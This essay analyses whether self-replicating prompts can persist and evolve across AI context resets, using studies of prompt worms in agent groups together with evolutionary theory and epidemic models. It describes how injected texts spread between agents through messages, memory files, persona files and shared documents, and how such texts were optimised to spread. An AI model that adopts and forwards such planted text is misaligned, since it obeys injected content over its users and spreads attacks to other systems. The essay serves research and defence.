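# Context resets and the persistence of self-replicating prompts

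## How a prompt copies itself and what a context reset removes

A self-replicating prompt, or prompt replicator, is text that leads a large language model to pass on the same text, or something close to it, to another model or to a later run of the same model. Researchers have bred such prompts on purpose and have also seen them arise unplanned when small models repeatedly answered their own output. Because genes and viruses also copy themselves, people have asked whether prompt replicators could evolve by natural selection, becoming better at spreading without anyone designing the improvements.

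A language model loses whatever it has read in a conversation when the software around it clears the text, which happens often. Some argue that prompt replicators therefore don't last long enough to evolve. Others reply that a chain of copies can outlast every copy in it, as a virus outlasts each infection. Which side is right depends on how a model holds text and how it loses it.

### The context window

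A language model consists largely of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets during training and which normally don't change when people use the model. An agent is a model that software equips with tools and lets act over many steps. *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's state as a pair, S = (θ, M), where θ is the weights and M is any memory that the surrounding software keeps. In the agents the paper studies, a conversation doesn't change θ.

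Any information the model has about a conversation must be in the text it is processing. *LiveMem* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as y_t ~ p_θ(y_t | C_t), meaning that the output y at time t is drawn at random from a probability distribution that depends only on the weights θ and the context C_t. A sentence that has left C_t can therefore affect the output only through other text that it gave rise to and that is still in C_t.

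The context window is the text a language model can take into account at one time. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory and contrasts it with the text the model was trained on. It includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the messages so far, documents, the results of tools such as web search, and the answer the model is writing. The model keeps nothing from turn to turn, even within one conversation. OpenAI tells developers that each request is "independent and stateless". A chat seems continuous because the software resends the earlier messages with each new one.

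Developers measure context windows in tokens, which are words or parts of words; 100 tokens make about 60 to 80 English words, according to Google's *Understand and count tokens*. By autumn 2026, windows of about a million tokens, or 600,000 to 800,000 words, had become normal for leading models. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives one million for chats with Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and 200,000 to 500,000 for some older models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 1,050,000, of which at most 922,000 can be input, and AI Toolbox (2026) lists 1,048,576 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. A prompt replicator of a thousand tokens would take up about a thousandth of such a window, so it could stay there for a long time before lack of room forced its removal. But developers often remove text before the window is full, because models recall things less accurately as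 the context grows.

Several research groups are trying to give models a memory that isn't stored as text. *LiveMem* adds a fixed-size state that keeps changing after the words have left the window. On LongMemEval, which tests recall of long chat histories, its best version scored 0.30, compared with 0.22 for the unmodified model and 0.55 for a system that looked up stored text. *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (2026) turns a user's past sessions into a small addition to the weights, but also keeps a searchable store of the sessions because names, dates and figures must be preserved exactly. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) reports that after a small model had updated its weights on whole books, it answered questions from the last 2,000 tokens no better than without the update. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026)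 is more hopeful, and describes a paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues, in which a model adjusts its own weights, as a possible turning point. If such methods reach ordinary products, clearing the context will no longer clear everything. For now, they are weak at recovering the exact wording a text needs to return unchanged.

### How text leaves the context

A context reset removes the text in the context, so the model starts again without it. The simplest way for this to happen is for the session to end. A session is the stretch of activity between two resets, such as one conversation in a browser tab. *Prometheus Mind* (2026) describes the context window as a model's only form of memory, and as a buffer that empties between sessions. The reset removes the user's messages, the files the model opened and the model's replies together, along with any instruction that somebody slipped into the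 conversation. Yang and colleagues point out that in an agent without long-term memory, the next session starts from exactly the same state as the last one did.

Anthropic notes that chat interfaces may also run the context window on a "first in, first out" basis, so that in a long session the oldest messages drop out as new ones arrive. *LiveMem* does this in blocks. When the total passes a threshold, it removes the oldest blocks until the rest fits, but it always keeps the system prompt. In this design, text in the system prompt therefore outlasts text in an early message, which is eventually removed. Developers can also remove text by type. Anthropic offers a setting that clears old tool results, so a web page that an agent fetched may be removed while the conversation around it remains.

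The third way is to replace the original text with a summary, which developers call compaction. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* explains that Claude replaces older turns with a summary it writes, and that the application can keep the most recent turns word for word. On paid Claude plans with code execution switched on, this happens automatically when a conversation nears the limit. Google's *Long context* also lists summarising among the ways to deal with a nearly full window. In OpenAI's version, the server produces an encrypted item that carries earlier state forward in fewer tokens and that people cannot read.

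Cutting and summarising are only partial resets, because the session goes on. Cutting leaves a prompt replicator intact until it disappears. A summary might drop it, report that a message asked for something to be forwarded, or restate the request in new words, in which case the model works from an altered version. If the summary is encrypted, the application's developer can't directly tell which of these happened.

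Memory features can carry information from one session into later ones. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how this developed in ChatGPT. In April 2024, ChatGPT could save short notes, mostly when a user asked it to. In April 2025, a background process began to draw on past chats, and in 2026 a new version of that process began handling most of ChatGPT's memory. By autumn 2026, that memory could draw on past chats, saved notes, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* adds that it does not retain every detail, and that temporary chats neither create nor update memories. None of this requires changing the model's weights, because the software stores information outside the context and puts some of it into a later one. Anything that can do this for a prompt replicator is a carrier, whether it is a product's memory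 or a file on an agent's disk.

### The life cycle of a prompt replicator

Prompt replicators entered the research literature in 2024 as a form of attack. In March, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi presented Morris II, a worm that spread between AI email assistants through text that the assistants copied into their own messages. In October, Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* showed a malicious prompt passing from agent to agent within a group.

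A self-replicating prompt spreads in four steps. A model reads the prompt, the model acts on it, one of those actions puts the same or a similar prompt where another model will come across it, and that model reads it. A host is a model instance or agent that has the prompt in its context or in files it will read again. A hop is the passage from one host to a new one, and it counts as one generation. A lineage is a chain of copies, each made from the one before.

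In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) set six agents, all running Claude Haiku 4.5, to work together on a coding project. One agent could only send messages, and its system prompt contained a text about the welfare of whales and an urge to spread the concern. It wrote to the other agents about whales, and they replied in a similar vein. One of them, which had started with ordinary instructions, then made the second hop by writing to others about a whale project. The researchers counted an agent as infected only if the notes in its memory file clearly argued for the cause.

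The cycle can break at any step. A model may read the text and ignore it, and in these experiments a short warning in the system prompt made nearly all agents do so. It may also take up the idea but never mention it. Or it may lose the text before passing it on, for example through a reset, which removes the copy in that one context but not in messages already sent.

How closely a copy matches the original depends on what does the copying. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that some earlier prompt replicators spread through shared storage that kept incoming text verbatim, so the software copied them and no agent had to adopt them. Others were strings of characters that forced a model to repeat them exactly but left it unable to do other work. The whale text spread by persuasion, and each agent put the idea in its own words.

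### What natural selection requires

Biologists usually state three conditions for evolution by natural selection, in a form that dates to Richard Lewontin's 1970 work. Individuals must differ from each other (variation). Offspring must resemble their parents in the ways they differ (heredity). Some variants must leave more offspring than others because of those differences (differences in reproduction). These conditions don't require living matter, so text can meet them.

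Suppose a short note that asks its reader to pass it on exists in two versions, one calling the matter "essential" and the other "vital". Ten hosts hold each version, and every host passes its note on and then loses it. In each round, every ten "essential" hosts produce ten new ones, while every ten "vital" hosts produce twelve, because models act on that word slightly more often. After five rounds, about 25 hosts hold the "vital" note and ten hold the "essential" one. This example uses real wording but invented rates.

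*Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues, approached these prompts from research on artificial life. The researchers gave a small language model a starting text, then repeatedly fed it its own latest answer and nothing else. Eventually the model began to repeat the same text. Across 15 runs per model, this took a median of 13 steps for Qwen, the smallest of the three models, 21 for TinyDolphin and about 191 for Mistral, the largest. In one sequence printed in the paper, Mistral never settled on an exact copy but kept the meaning while changing details, such as writing "essential" in one round and "vital" in the next.

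This set-up allowed variation and a loose kind of heredity, but no differences in reproduction, because every text had exactly one successor. In another set-up, called a soup, several texts shared a population and each new text replaced an old one. The make-up of the population changed, but partly for a reason that has little to do with selection. TinyDolphin answered in English whatever language it was given, so the other languages disappeared. One soup started from the Declaration of Human Rights and, more than 900 messages later, consisted of comments on faulty web-design code. Hardly anything of the original remained even though the chain of texts was unbroken, so a lineage can continue without the heredity that selection requires.

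Of the three conditions, resets threaten variation least, because models already reword what they pass on and a summary adds another rewording.

Heredity is more vulnerable. If a session ends before the host has passed the text on or stored it anywhere, that branch of the lineage ends too. A summary can do subtler damage, because it will rarely preserve the exact tokens, though it may well preserve the meaning. Stenzel and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of match from a third, in which a model assigns the texts the same numerical representation. If the "vital" note owes its advantage to that one word and a summary replaces it with "important", the note survives but loses that advantage. A variant whose advantage comes from the content of its request rather than the wording would be more likely to keep it.

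Whether some variants reproduce more than others depends largely on when resets happen. If every reset comes before the host can pass anything on, no variant leaves any successors. If hosts can pass notes on before a reset, one variant can still spread more than another, but it has to do so over many rounds to make a lasting difference. In the invented example, a single round raises the share of hosts carrying the "vital" note from half to about 55 per cent, a gain that chance could easily undo in a population of twenty.

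## The argument that resets rule out evolution

If software keeps clearing a model's context, a prompt that lives there seems to have no time to evolve. This argument has no recognised author or standard wording, but it goes roughly like this:

1. A prompt replicator exists only while it is in a model's context.
2. Every context ends.
3. Natural selection cannot act on something that ends so soon.
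4. Therefore, prompt replicators cannot evolve by natural selection.

The conclusion that resets rule out evolution could mean three things. It could mean only that no copy lasts, because each copy disappears with its context. It could mean that no lineage lasts, because resets eventually break every chain of copies. Or it could mean that a lineage can last for a while, but not long enough for adaptation, the gradual build-up of changes that help the text spread.

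A chain letter can keep circulating without any copy lasting long or the wording adapting. Suppose everyone who gets the letter copies it out once, posts the copy to a friend and throws the original away within a week. After a year, about fifty people have held the letter, and the lineage has continued even though no surviving copy is more than a week old. The letter hasn't adapted, because everyone makes exactly one copy whatever the wording. We therefore can't infer from how long people keep the letter whether the chain will continue, or from the chain's survival whether its wording has become more persuasive.

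### Whether text in a file is a copy

The claim that a prompt replicator exists only in a context looks doubtful when an agent can write files. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran a second set of experiments, separate from their coding project, in which the software wiped each agent's context between sessions and the agent relied on files for continuity. Each agent had a memory file, which started empty, and a file called SOUL.md that described its character and goals. The researchers borrowed this setup from OpenClaw, a popular program for running autonomous agents. The software inserts SOUL.md into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a prompt replicator in that file returns to the context before the agent does anything.

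A defender of the premise could reply that the file holds only a record of the replicator, because text on a disk does nothing. On this view, the replicator comes into existence when a model reads the text, stops existing at the reset, and comes into existence again the next time a model reads it.

Biology has similar cases. A virus particle outside a cell can't copy its genome and does nothing until it meets a suitable cell, but biologists still count it as a virus. A dormant seed is a weaker comparison because it contains a living embryo with its own cellular machinery, which a text file lacks. The closest match is probably a chain letter left in a drawer. The letter is only words on paper, but the chain resumes if someone finds it and copies it out. If someone throws it away instead, that branch of the chain ends.

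None of these things can copy itself unaided, but neither can a gene. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) discusses critics, among them Richard Lewontin, who took talk of self-replicating genes to mean that a strand of DNA on a glass slide might start replicating by itself. No biologist has held that view, since DNA needs elaborate molecular machinery. The encyclopedia compares this with a photocopier, which does all the copying although its users care only about the page. A prompt in a context window also needs outside machinery, because the model does the copying. If that need made text in a file a mere record, text in a context window would be a mere record too.

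The biologist Richard Dawkins, who introduced the word "replicator" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), accepted that inert storage can hold instructions. In a later book he described willow seeds carrying DNA through the air and wrote that "it couldn't be any plainer if it were raining floppy disks". He defined a replicator in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982) as "anything in the universe of which copies are made", which includes text files.

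Raymond Douglas takes a similar view of AI in *Persona Parasitology* (2026), an essay about "spiral personas", chatbot characters that spread between users and models, partly through text that people post online. He argues that the persona is more like a symptom, and that the replicator is a pattern of information that can exist in models and in people. He compares the replicator to a virus rather than a bacterium because it cannot move or act by itself.

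A definition this broad may not explain what causes what. The philosopher James Griesemer, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, raises this objection to a theory of genes as pure information, with no reference to any concrete mechanism, and it applies to prompts as well. A research paper that quotes a prompt replicator word for word contains a copy of it, but we can't tell from this whether any agent will ever read the copy, let alone obey it.

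Whether a file contains a copy is therefore a separate question from whether it makes an agent a host. To answer the second question in their wiped-context experiments, Papadopoulos and colleagues had a language model inspect each agent's files. They counted an agent as infected only if the files substantially reflected the text's content and also held instructions likely to make the agent spread it after waking up again. A note such as "another agent asked me to forward something about whales, and I declined" would not meet these criteria. It is only a record, since an agent that reads it learns that the prompt existed but has nothing to pass on.

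Many stored copies will never lead to another copy. Dawkins called these "dead-end replicators". Most of the DNA in an animal's body is of this kind, since the genes in a skin cell, for example, will never reach the animal's offspring. Animals still evolve because some of their DNA is in eggs and sperm. Similarly, a lineage of prompts can lose nearly all its copies to unread logs and closed chats and still evolve, if enough of the others get back into a context.

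Defining "replicator" as only text that a model is currently processing would make the premise true by definition, but the premise would then no longer show that resets rule out evolution. If each active spell leaves behind the file that starts the next one, some variants can still become more common than others over many spells, whatever we call the file.

In some settings the premise is true. If a person opens a temporary chat with no memory, no tools and no connection to other agents, and copies nothing out of it, then any prompt replicator in that chat is gone when the chat ends. The argument succeeds for chats like this. Its critics can accept that, because they only need the premise to be false in some other settings.

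### Contexts end, but not together

The premise that every context ends is close to true. A long-running agent might go for weeks without a full reset, but its software will usually cut or summarise old text. This limits how long one copy of a prompt survives in a context, but not how many copies the host can make first. If an agent writes to twenty others in its first minute, the prompt may already have twenty successors when the session closes.

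Contexts also end at different times. Suppose two agents keep no files but can message each other, and both have the same text in context. The software clears the first agent's context at one o'clock. The second agent sends it the text at two, and the software clears the second agent's context at three. The first agent can then send the text back. This could go on indefinitely, so a lineage could survive repeated resets even if the text never existed outside a context except while being sent.

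To end every lineage, a reset would have to reach all the hosts at the same time and leave no copies of the text in files or unread messages. An operator can do this by shutting down a whole group of agents and deleting their disks, provided no agent has sent the text outside the group. Ordinary resets, however, clear only one context at a time.

### Two meanings of "lasting"

Natural selection does need something to last, and a defender of the argument could cite Dawkins. He listed three properties of a successful replicator: longevity, fecundity (how many copies it produces) and copying-fidelity (how accurate those copies are). A prompt that disappears within the hour seems to lack longevity.

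But Dawkins used "longevity" in more than one sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his 1976 account included the stability of the individual molecule, but by 1982 he meant how long a type of gene lasts through copies passed down by descent. The theory couldn't have depended on individual molecules lasting, because a gene loses half its substance each time a cell divides, while the information in its structure endures.

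The argument about resets switches between these two senses. "Every context ends" is about a copy. "Natural selection cannot act on something that ends so soon" is plausible of a lineage, because a lineage that stops after one or two generations leaves no time for one variant to displace another, but it is false of a copy. A bacterium can divide twenty minutes after it forms, and the original cell then no longer exists as an individual, yet bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics. The argument needs the extra claim that the lineage ends when the copies end, which its critics deny.

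A copy has to survive until something copies it, but that may take only seconds. Whether a lineage continues depends on how many new hosts each host infects, on average, before losing the text.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also provide something close to a counterexample. To find texts that would spread even when contexts were wiped, they tested candidates on chains of two hops and scored them on how well they spread and kept their message. They then gave the best ones, along with transcripts, to a language model, which wrote new variants for the next round. A kind of selection was therefore acting on the texts even though every context they had appeared in had ended. This selection was artificial, though. The researchers chose the scoring criteria and preserved the winning texts between rounds, so the lineages never had to survive by themselves for more than two hops at a time. The experiment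 shows that differences between texts can still matter after a reset, but not that an unattended lineage would improve.

Copying-fidelity is a more serious obstacle than longevity. George Williams, the biologist whose 1966 book inspired much of *The Selfish Gene*, defined a gene in evolutionary terms as hereditary information under a selection bias "equal to several or many times its rate of endogenous change". This means selection has to favour or disfavour a variant much faster than copying errors alter it. The definition doesn't mention DNA, so we can apply it to text.

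In the invented example of the two notes, ten "vital" hosts produce twelve new ones, while ten "essential" hosts produce only ten. If models sometimes reword the note as they pass it on, and one copy in six loses the word "vital", only ten of the twelve new hosts keep it and the advantage is gone. Williams's standard is stricter than breaking even, because it requires the advantage to be "several times" the rate of change. An advantage of 20 per cent would meet that standard only if models lost the word in no more than about one copy in twenty.

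How much rewording matters also depends on the length of the text. Dawkins defined a gene as a portion of chromosome that potentially lasts for enough generations to serve as a unit of natural selection. He stressed that this portion might be very short, because matching chromosomes swap segments in sexual reproduction, and a short stretch is more likely than a long one to stay intact. Summaries probably do something similar to prompts. A thousand-word manifesto has little chance of surviving ten summaries intact, but a one-line request to tell the next agent might survive. Selection could then act on that line, while the rest of the manifesto changes or disappears.

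Dawkins measured duration in generations, which gives the most moderate form of the sceptical argument its strongest point. This form accepts that lineages outlast their copies but doubts that they go through enough generations to adapt. Douglas writes that if a generation takes days to weeks and the affected population is sparse, there will not be many reproductive cycles, and distinct strains may take longer to appear. Whether there are enough generations is an empirical question that depends on how fast prompts spread, how large the advantages are and how many hosts there are.

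### The replicator and the agent that carries it

The argument may appeal to people partly because they mistake the agent for the thing that would have to evolve. The mistake is natural because the agent conspicuously disappears when a session ends, along with its manner, goals and memory of the conversation.

The philosopher David Hull separated the two roles in 1980. He defined a replicator as something that passes on its structure largely intact when copied, and an interactor as something that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole and so affects which replicators get copied more. In most animals, the genes are the replicators and the body is the main interactor. Hull defined selection as the process in which interactors die out or multiply at different rates, which causes replicators to persist at different rates.

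For prompts, the text is the replicator and the agent acting on it is the interactor. A reset ends the interactor, but this no more prevents evolution than an animal's death does, as long as the text has already been copied outside the agent's context. Resets can even contribute to selection. If users close a chat sooner when a text makes the agent keep bringing up whales, that text loses hosts faster than texts that make the agent more pleasant to talk to.

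Hull's account is harder for prompts to satisfy in another respect, because it requires a replicator to pass on its structure largely intact. An agent that reads a text about whales and then writes its own plea for them passes on the theme but little of the text's structure. By Hull's standard, such a plea might not be a replicator.

Peter Godfrey-Smith, another philosopher of biology, set a looser standard in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). He argued that evolution requires reproduction, meaning that new individuals arise from parents and resemble them to some degree, and that faithful replication is only the extreme case. He also distinguished things that reproduce with their own machinery, such as bacteria, from scaffolded reproducers, such as viruses and chromosomes, which depend on machinery outside themselves. A prompt replicator fits the second description well,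 with the model and its software as the scaffold. So relying on a model to do the copying doesn't disqualify a prompt, and neither does rewording, if the new version still resembles the old one enough.

Godfrey-Smith holds that populations can be more or less Darwinian. Clear cases have reliable inheritance, and their differences in reproduction depend mostly on what the individuals themselves are like. Marginal cases lack one or both of these features. This scale is a better way to think about resets than asking whether they rule out evolution. When one note leaves more successors than another, the population is closer to a clear case if the note's wording persuaded more agents, and closer to a marginal one if its host's session happened to run until evening while the other's crashed at noon, even though the number of successors may be the same either way. Frequent resets at random moments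 make a population more marginal.

It also matters whether a text has identifiable parents. In the wiped-context experiments, each session connected one infected agent with one uninfected agent, so every new host had a single source. In the coding experiment that Papadopoulos and colleagues ran, agents could message one another and read shared files, so a note about whales in one agent's memory might draw on messages from several others. Douglas lists this kind of free mixing among the ways AI personas differ from biological parasites, and he thinks it might speed up adaptation or make lineages less coherent. Both seem possible. An agent that combines the best lines of two messages helps the text spread, but after a few rounds there may be no lineage left to follow.

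### What forum sceptics say

Some of the sharpest objections come from comments on internet forums, and they are mostly not about resets. A reader commenting under *Persona Parasitology* wrote that spiral personas "simply do not evolve according to Darwinian natural selection", because training produces them. On this account, developers adjust a model's weights step by step so that it predicts text well or earns high scores, and everything the model later does is a by-product of that process. There are essentially no reproductive loops, unless copying the weights to another disk counts as a birth and deleting them counts as a death. Even then, the copies contain no errors. By the commenter's figures, human reproduction makes about one error per 250 million letters of DNA across a genome of 3.2 billion, which gives selection roughly 13 new mutations to work on each time. The commenter concludes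 that making AI systems evolve in this way would take non-trivial engineering.

The distinction between copy and lineage doesn't answer this objection, because the objection doesn't depend on copies being short-lived. Its weakness is that it treats the weights as the genome. Software does copy weights exactly, and developers do decide which models to train next. But models constantly reword prompts, so prompts vary a lot, and part of the engineering already exists in agents that keep files and send each other messages.

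The objection is partly right, because similar personas in many places may all come from the same training rather than from one another. The commenter gives an example, though for a different purpose. The commenter asked early versions of OpenAI's models for a persona whose name the model would be likely to guess again in every session, without memory between sessions, and one result was called Nova. If a name recurs because the same weights keep producing it, no chain of copies is needed to explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar requirement for genes in Dawkins's theory, where identical structure isn't enough and the genes must be replicas that form a tree of descent. Anyone who claims that a prompt is evolving in the wild therefore has to show that later copies came from earlier ones.

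A second commenter under the essay argued similarly that the strange language of spiral personas is a fairly simple habit that training rewarded in one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and that the talk of "spores" is just decoration. The commenter's evidence was that new cases seem to have stopped forming at scale once GPT-4o was gone. If that's correct, it counts against lineages that can move freely between models. It doesn't exclude a lineage that depended on GPT-4o and died out with it, as a parasite can die out with its only host species. Douglas had already listed this possibility, noting that companies replace models within months and that lineages might often go extinct as a result. So there is a respectable case that no lineage lasts, but it rests mainly on companies retiring models, not on context resets.

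A third reader questioned whether selection would be the main cause of change even if lineages did last. Biological parasites can improve only by mutation and selection, whereas an AI system could work out what would persuade its audience and write that. Douglas replied that there is a middle ground, which he compared to human culture. People developed ways of preparing food without knowing why they worked, and the successful ones spread. He tentatively expects any single AI's reasoning to cover only a small part of the possibilities, so that selection would still cause much of the change, but says he is very unsure. The objection still applies when copies are distinguished from lineages, because a text that has become better at spreading isn't proof of natural selection if a clever agent rewrote it with that aim.

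In another forum exchange, one participant argued that an agent evolves within a single conversation, because at each step it keeps some of the text in its context, drops some and adds more. The other replied that this is evolution only in the sense of gradual change, and that nothing in a single conversation exerts selective pressure. The second participant is largely right, because each text has only one successor, as when Stenzel and colleagues fed a model its own answers. A summary that keeps three notes out of ten does sort them, but the three don't then multiply. This point holds with or without resets, but only within one conversation. The second participant accepted that prompts can undergo something like Darwinian evolution across many conversations, as people find out which ones work better.

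## When a lineage outlives its copies: the comparison with viruses

A lineage can survive context resets if each infected host infects, on average, more than one other before it loses the text. A host that keeps the text for an hour and infects two others contributes more to the lineage's survival than one that keeps it for a year and infects none.

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new hosts that one host infects before losing the text. Epidemiologists use the same number for diseases. In *Stochastic epidemics in a homogeneous community*, Britton and Pardoux (2018) calculate it by multiplying how often an infected individual meets others, how likely each meeting is to infect them, and how long the individual stays infectious. Resets shorten the infectious period, provided no file brings the text back afterwards. If hosts keep the text for half as long, R halves unless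 the text reaches more agents per hour or infects a larger share of the agents it reaches.

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula for unsafe behaviour that spreads between agent sessions. R is the number of times an infected session hands its state on, multiplied by the chance that the recipient adopts it. The paper does not estimate R for any real group of agents, because that would take experiments recording how often the agents make contact and how quickly they recover.

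### A reset as recovery without immunity

An agent that has lost the text completely is back where it was before it met the text, so it can catch it again. Some human infections work like this. People who recover from gonorrhoea, for example, gain little or no immunity. Epidemiologists describe such infections with the susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model:

dI/dt = bI(1 − I) − gI

Here, I is the share of hosts that have the text, and dI/dt is how fast that share changes. The rate b is how many others one infected host would infect per hour if none of them had the text yet. The factor (1 − I) accounts for meetings with hosts that already have it, which produce no new infections. The rate g at which hosts lose the text is 1 divided by the average time they keep it.

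While the text is rare, its share grows if b is larger than g, that is, if R = b/g is above 1. As the text becomes common, infected hosts meet fewer clean ones, until gains and losses balance at I = 1 − 1/R. Schreiber, Huang and colleagues (2020) proved the equivalent result for a discrete-time version of the model in *Extinction and quasi-stationarity for discrete-time, endemic SIS and SIR models*. If R is 1 or less, the infected share falls towards zero. If R is above 1, the share approaches the same steady level from any starting point above zero.

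Suppose an infected host infects another every two hours, so b is 0.5 per hour. If hosts lose the text after one hour on average, R is 0.5. Ten infected hosts then infect about five more, those five infect two or three, and the lineage soon dies out. If hosts keep the text for 24 hours on average, R is 12 and the text spreads until about 92 per cent of hosts carry it. R is 1 when hosts keep the text for an average of two hours.

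The share of infected hosts stays steady even though individual hosts keep losing the text and catching it again. In a population of 1,000 hosts with R = 12, about 38 hosts lose the text every hour and about 38 catch it. A typical host has the text for a day, is free of it for a little over two hours, and then catches it again. Over a month, it loses the text about 27 times.

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used a similar equation in *Agent Smith* to model AI agents that chatted in random pairs: dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc, where c is the share of infected agents. The infection term is halved because only one agent in each pair could infect the other. The infection therefore lasts only if β is more than twice γ, in which case the infected share settles at 1 − 2γ/β. The recovery rate γ depended on the size of each agent's memory, because a full memory dropped its oldest item whenever a new one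 arrived.

Such predictions depend heavily on the recovery rate. *AgentWorm* (2026), which studies attacks that spread among OpenClaw agents, assumes that each agent contacts five others per cycle and that operators clear 5 per cent of infections per cycle, so an infection lasts 20 cycles on average. In its experiments, 40 per cent of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model. Even for that model, it projects that about 95 per cent of agents end up infected. If agents instead lost the text after every cycle, R would be 5 × 0.40 = 2, and the share of infected agents would settle at about half.

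### How chance ends a lineage

The SIS equation describes averages, but a lineage that starts with one host can die out by chance even when R is well above 1. Mathematicians calculate how likely this is by treating the start of an outbreak as a branching process, in which each infected host independently infects a random number of others. Britton and Pardoux show that this works while the number of infections is well below the square root of the population (well below 100 in a population of 10,000), because two infected hosts then rarely meet the same third one.

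According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, a text that infects a new agent with probability p will tend to spread if each infected agent meets more than 1/p others. In their tests, agents that carried the text in their SOUL.md file infected the other agent in 55 per cent of meetings, so the threshold is about 1.8 meetings per infected agent.

If every host has only one meeting, the lineage can't branch, and it needs ten successes in a row to reach ten hops. The chance of that is 0.55 to the tenth power, or about 0.25 per cent.

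With two meetings per host, R is 1.1. Let z be the probability that a lineage starting from one host eventually dies out. A meeting produces no lasting line if it fails (probability 0.45) or if it succeeds but the new host's line later dies out (probability 0.55z). The lineage dies out only if both meetings end in one of these two ways, so z = (0.45 + 0.55z)². The solutions are 1 and about 0.67, and by branching theory the smaller one is the true probability. With three meetings, the exponent becomes 3 and z falls to about 0.15.

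| Meetings per host | R | Chance of reaching ten hops | Chance of eventual extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.25% | 100% |
| 2 | 1.1 | 42% | 67% |
| 3 | 1.65 | 85% | 15% |

A lineage is over 160 times as likely to reach ten hops when each host has two meetings instead of one. Repeated introductions also help. If someone releases the text in ten separate places and each host has two meetings, the chance that all ten lineages die out is about 2 per cent.

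These figures assume that the text stays equally persuasive at every hop and that every host has the same number of meetings. If resets come at random times, as in the SIS model, some hosts lose the text before meeting anyone and others keep it for many meetings. *The effect of seasonal birth pulses on pathogen persistence*, a study of infections in wild mammals, gives the standard result that one case starts an epidemic with probability 1 − 1/R. At R = 1.65, that is about 39 per cent, compared with 85 per cent when every host has exactly three meetings. Random resets are therefore worse for a new lineage than regular ones, even if hosts keep the text for the same time on average.

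A lineage that survives its first few generations is much safer, because it dies out only if all of its many hosts lose the text without passing it on. Extinction is eventually certain in any finite population, but Schreiber and colleagues found that when R is above 1, the expected time to extinction grows exponentially with the number of hosts. *Extinction times in the subcritical stochastic SIS logistic epidemic* (2013) shows that when R is below 1, the infection dies out in a time proportional to the logarithm of the population, so a million hosts would keep it going only about twice as long as a thousand.

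### How measles lasts

Some viruses can persist between one illness and the next. The chickenpox virus stays dormant in nerve cells and can return decades later as shingles, which can give chickenpox to a child. Norovirus can remain infectious on a door handle for days. By contrast, the measles virus survives for only about two hours in the air or on surfaces, and it doesn't usually persist in people who have recovered.

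A branch of a measles lineage therefore ends unless each person in it infects another within two weeks. Conlan and Grenfell (2007), in *Seasonality and the persistence and invasion of measles*, give about eight days from infection until a person becomes infectious, followed by about five infectious days. Measles has nevertheless circulated for many centuries, and a chain of infections lasting a hundred years passes through more than 3,000 people.

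Measles can persist only in large communities. People who recover are immune for life, so an epidemic uses up its hosts, and the virus then depends on newborn children. In a small town, the last infected person may recover before enough children have been born, and the disease disappears until a traveller brings it back. Epidemiologists call the smallest population in which this rarely happens the critical community size, which for measles is about 250,000 to 500,000 people. The researcher Francis Black suggested that measles could not have established itself in humans before the first large cities of Mesopotamia.

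Spreading fast can even make it harder for an infection to persist. When measles reached the Faroe Islands in 1846, Fiji in 1875 and Greenland in 1951, it infected almost everyone within months and then ran out of people to infect. Conlan and Grenfell therefore distinguish the conditions for invading a population from those for persisting in it. An R above 1 is enough to invade, but an infection that confers immunity also needs a steady supply of new hosts to persist.

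Something similar happened when *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated groups of 30 AI assistants whose users exchanged documents. Each assistant infected in the first 15 time steps went on to infect 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, depending on the model. For those infected in the next 15 steps, the average was 0.4 to 0.9, because fewer clean assistants were left. The early figures are rough because they rest on only 19 to 30 infections per model, and one assistant that infected 19 others raised the highest figure. The assistants kept their memory files throughout, so the text ran out of new hosts, much as measles did on the islands.

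In these simulations, resets would have shortened each infection but also created more clean hosts. An assistant's infection typically came ten steps before the infections it caused. Resetting every assistant ten steps after it caught the text would have prevented at most about half of the infections, and probably fewer, because documents the assistants had already written would have continued to infect readers.

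The text persisted in documents outside the assistants, which made it more like norovirus on a door handle than like measles. One document directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps. In another run, one lineage infected no assistants for 23 steps and then infected five more, because its documents were still in circulation. The paper concludes that wiping an assistant's memory doesn't end an outbreak, because the next document can reinfect it. A reproduction number (R) calculated only from the time a text stays in an assistant's memory would therefore be too low.

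### Whether reset hosts can catch the text again

If a reset host becomes fully susceptible again, a prompt lineage can persist in a much smaller population than measles can. *Estimating the Duration of Pertussis Immunity Using Epidemiological Signatures* found a similar pattern in its model of whooping cough, which people can catch more than once. The critical community size, the smallest population in which the disease persists, rose gradually with the duration of immunity. Before vaccination, however, even when immunity disappeared very quickly, this size was only slightly below the 150,000 to 250,000 people estimated from records for England and Wales.

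The SIS model goes further, because hosts have no immunity at all. To estimate how many hosts it needs, we can borrow a rule of thumb from Britton and Pardoux, who admit that it is somewhat arbitrary. An infection is fairly safe from quick extinction if the average number of infected individuals is at least three standard deviations above zero. In the SIS model with N hosts, the average is N(1 − 1/R) and the standard deviation is about √(N/R), so the smallest safe population is

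N = 9R/(R − 1)²

At R = 1.1, this gives about 1,000 hosts, and at R = 1.65 it gives about 35. The second figure is especially rough, because the approximation works best in large populations. Both are far below the hundreds of thousands that measles needs, even though measles spreads much faster.

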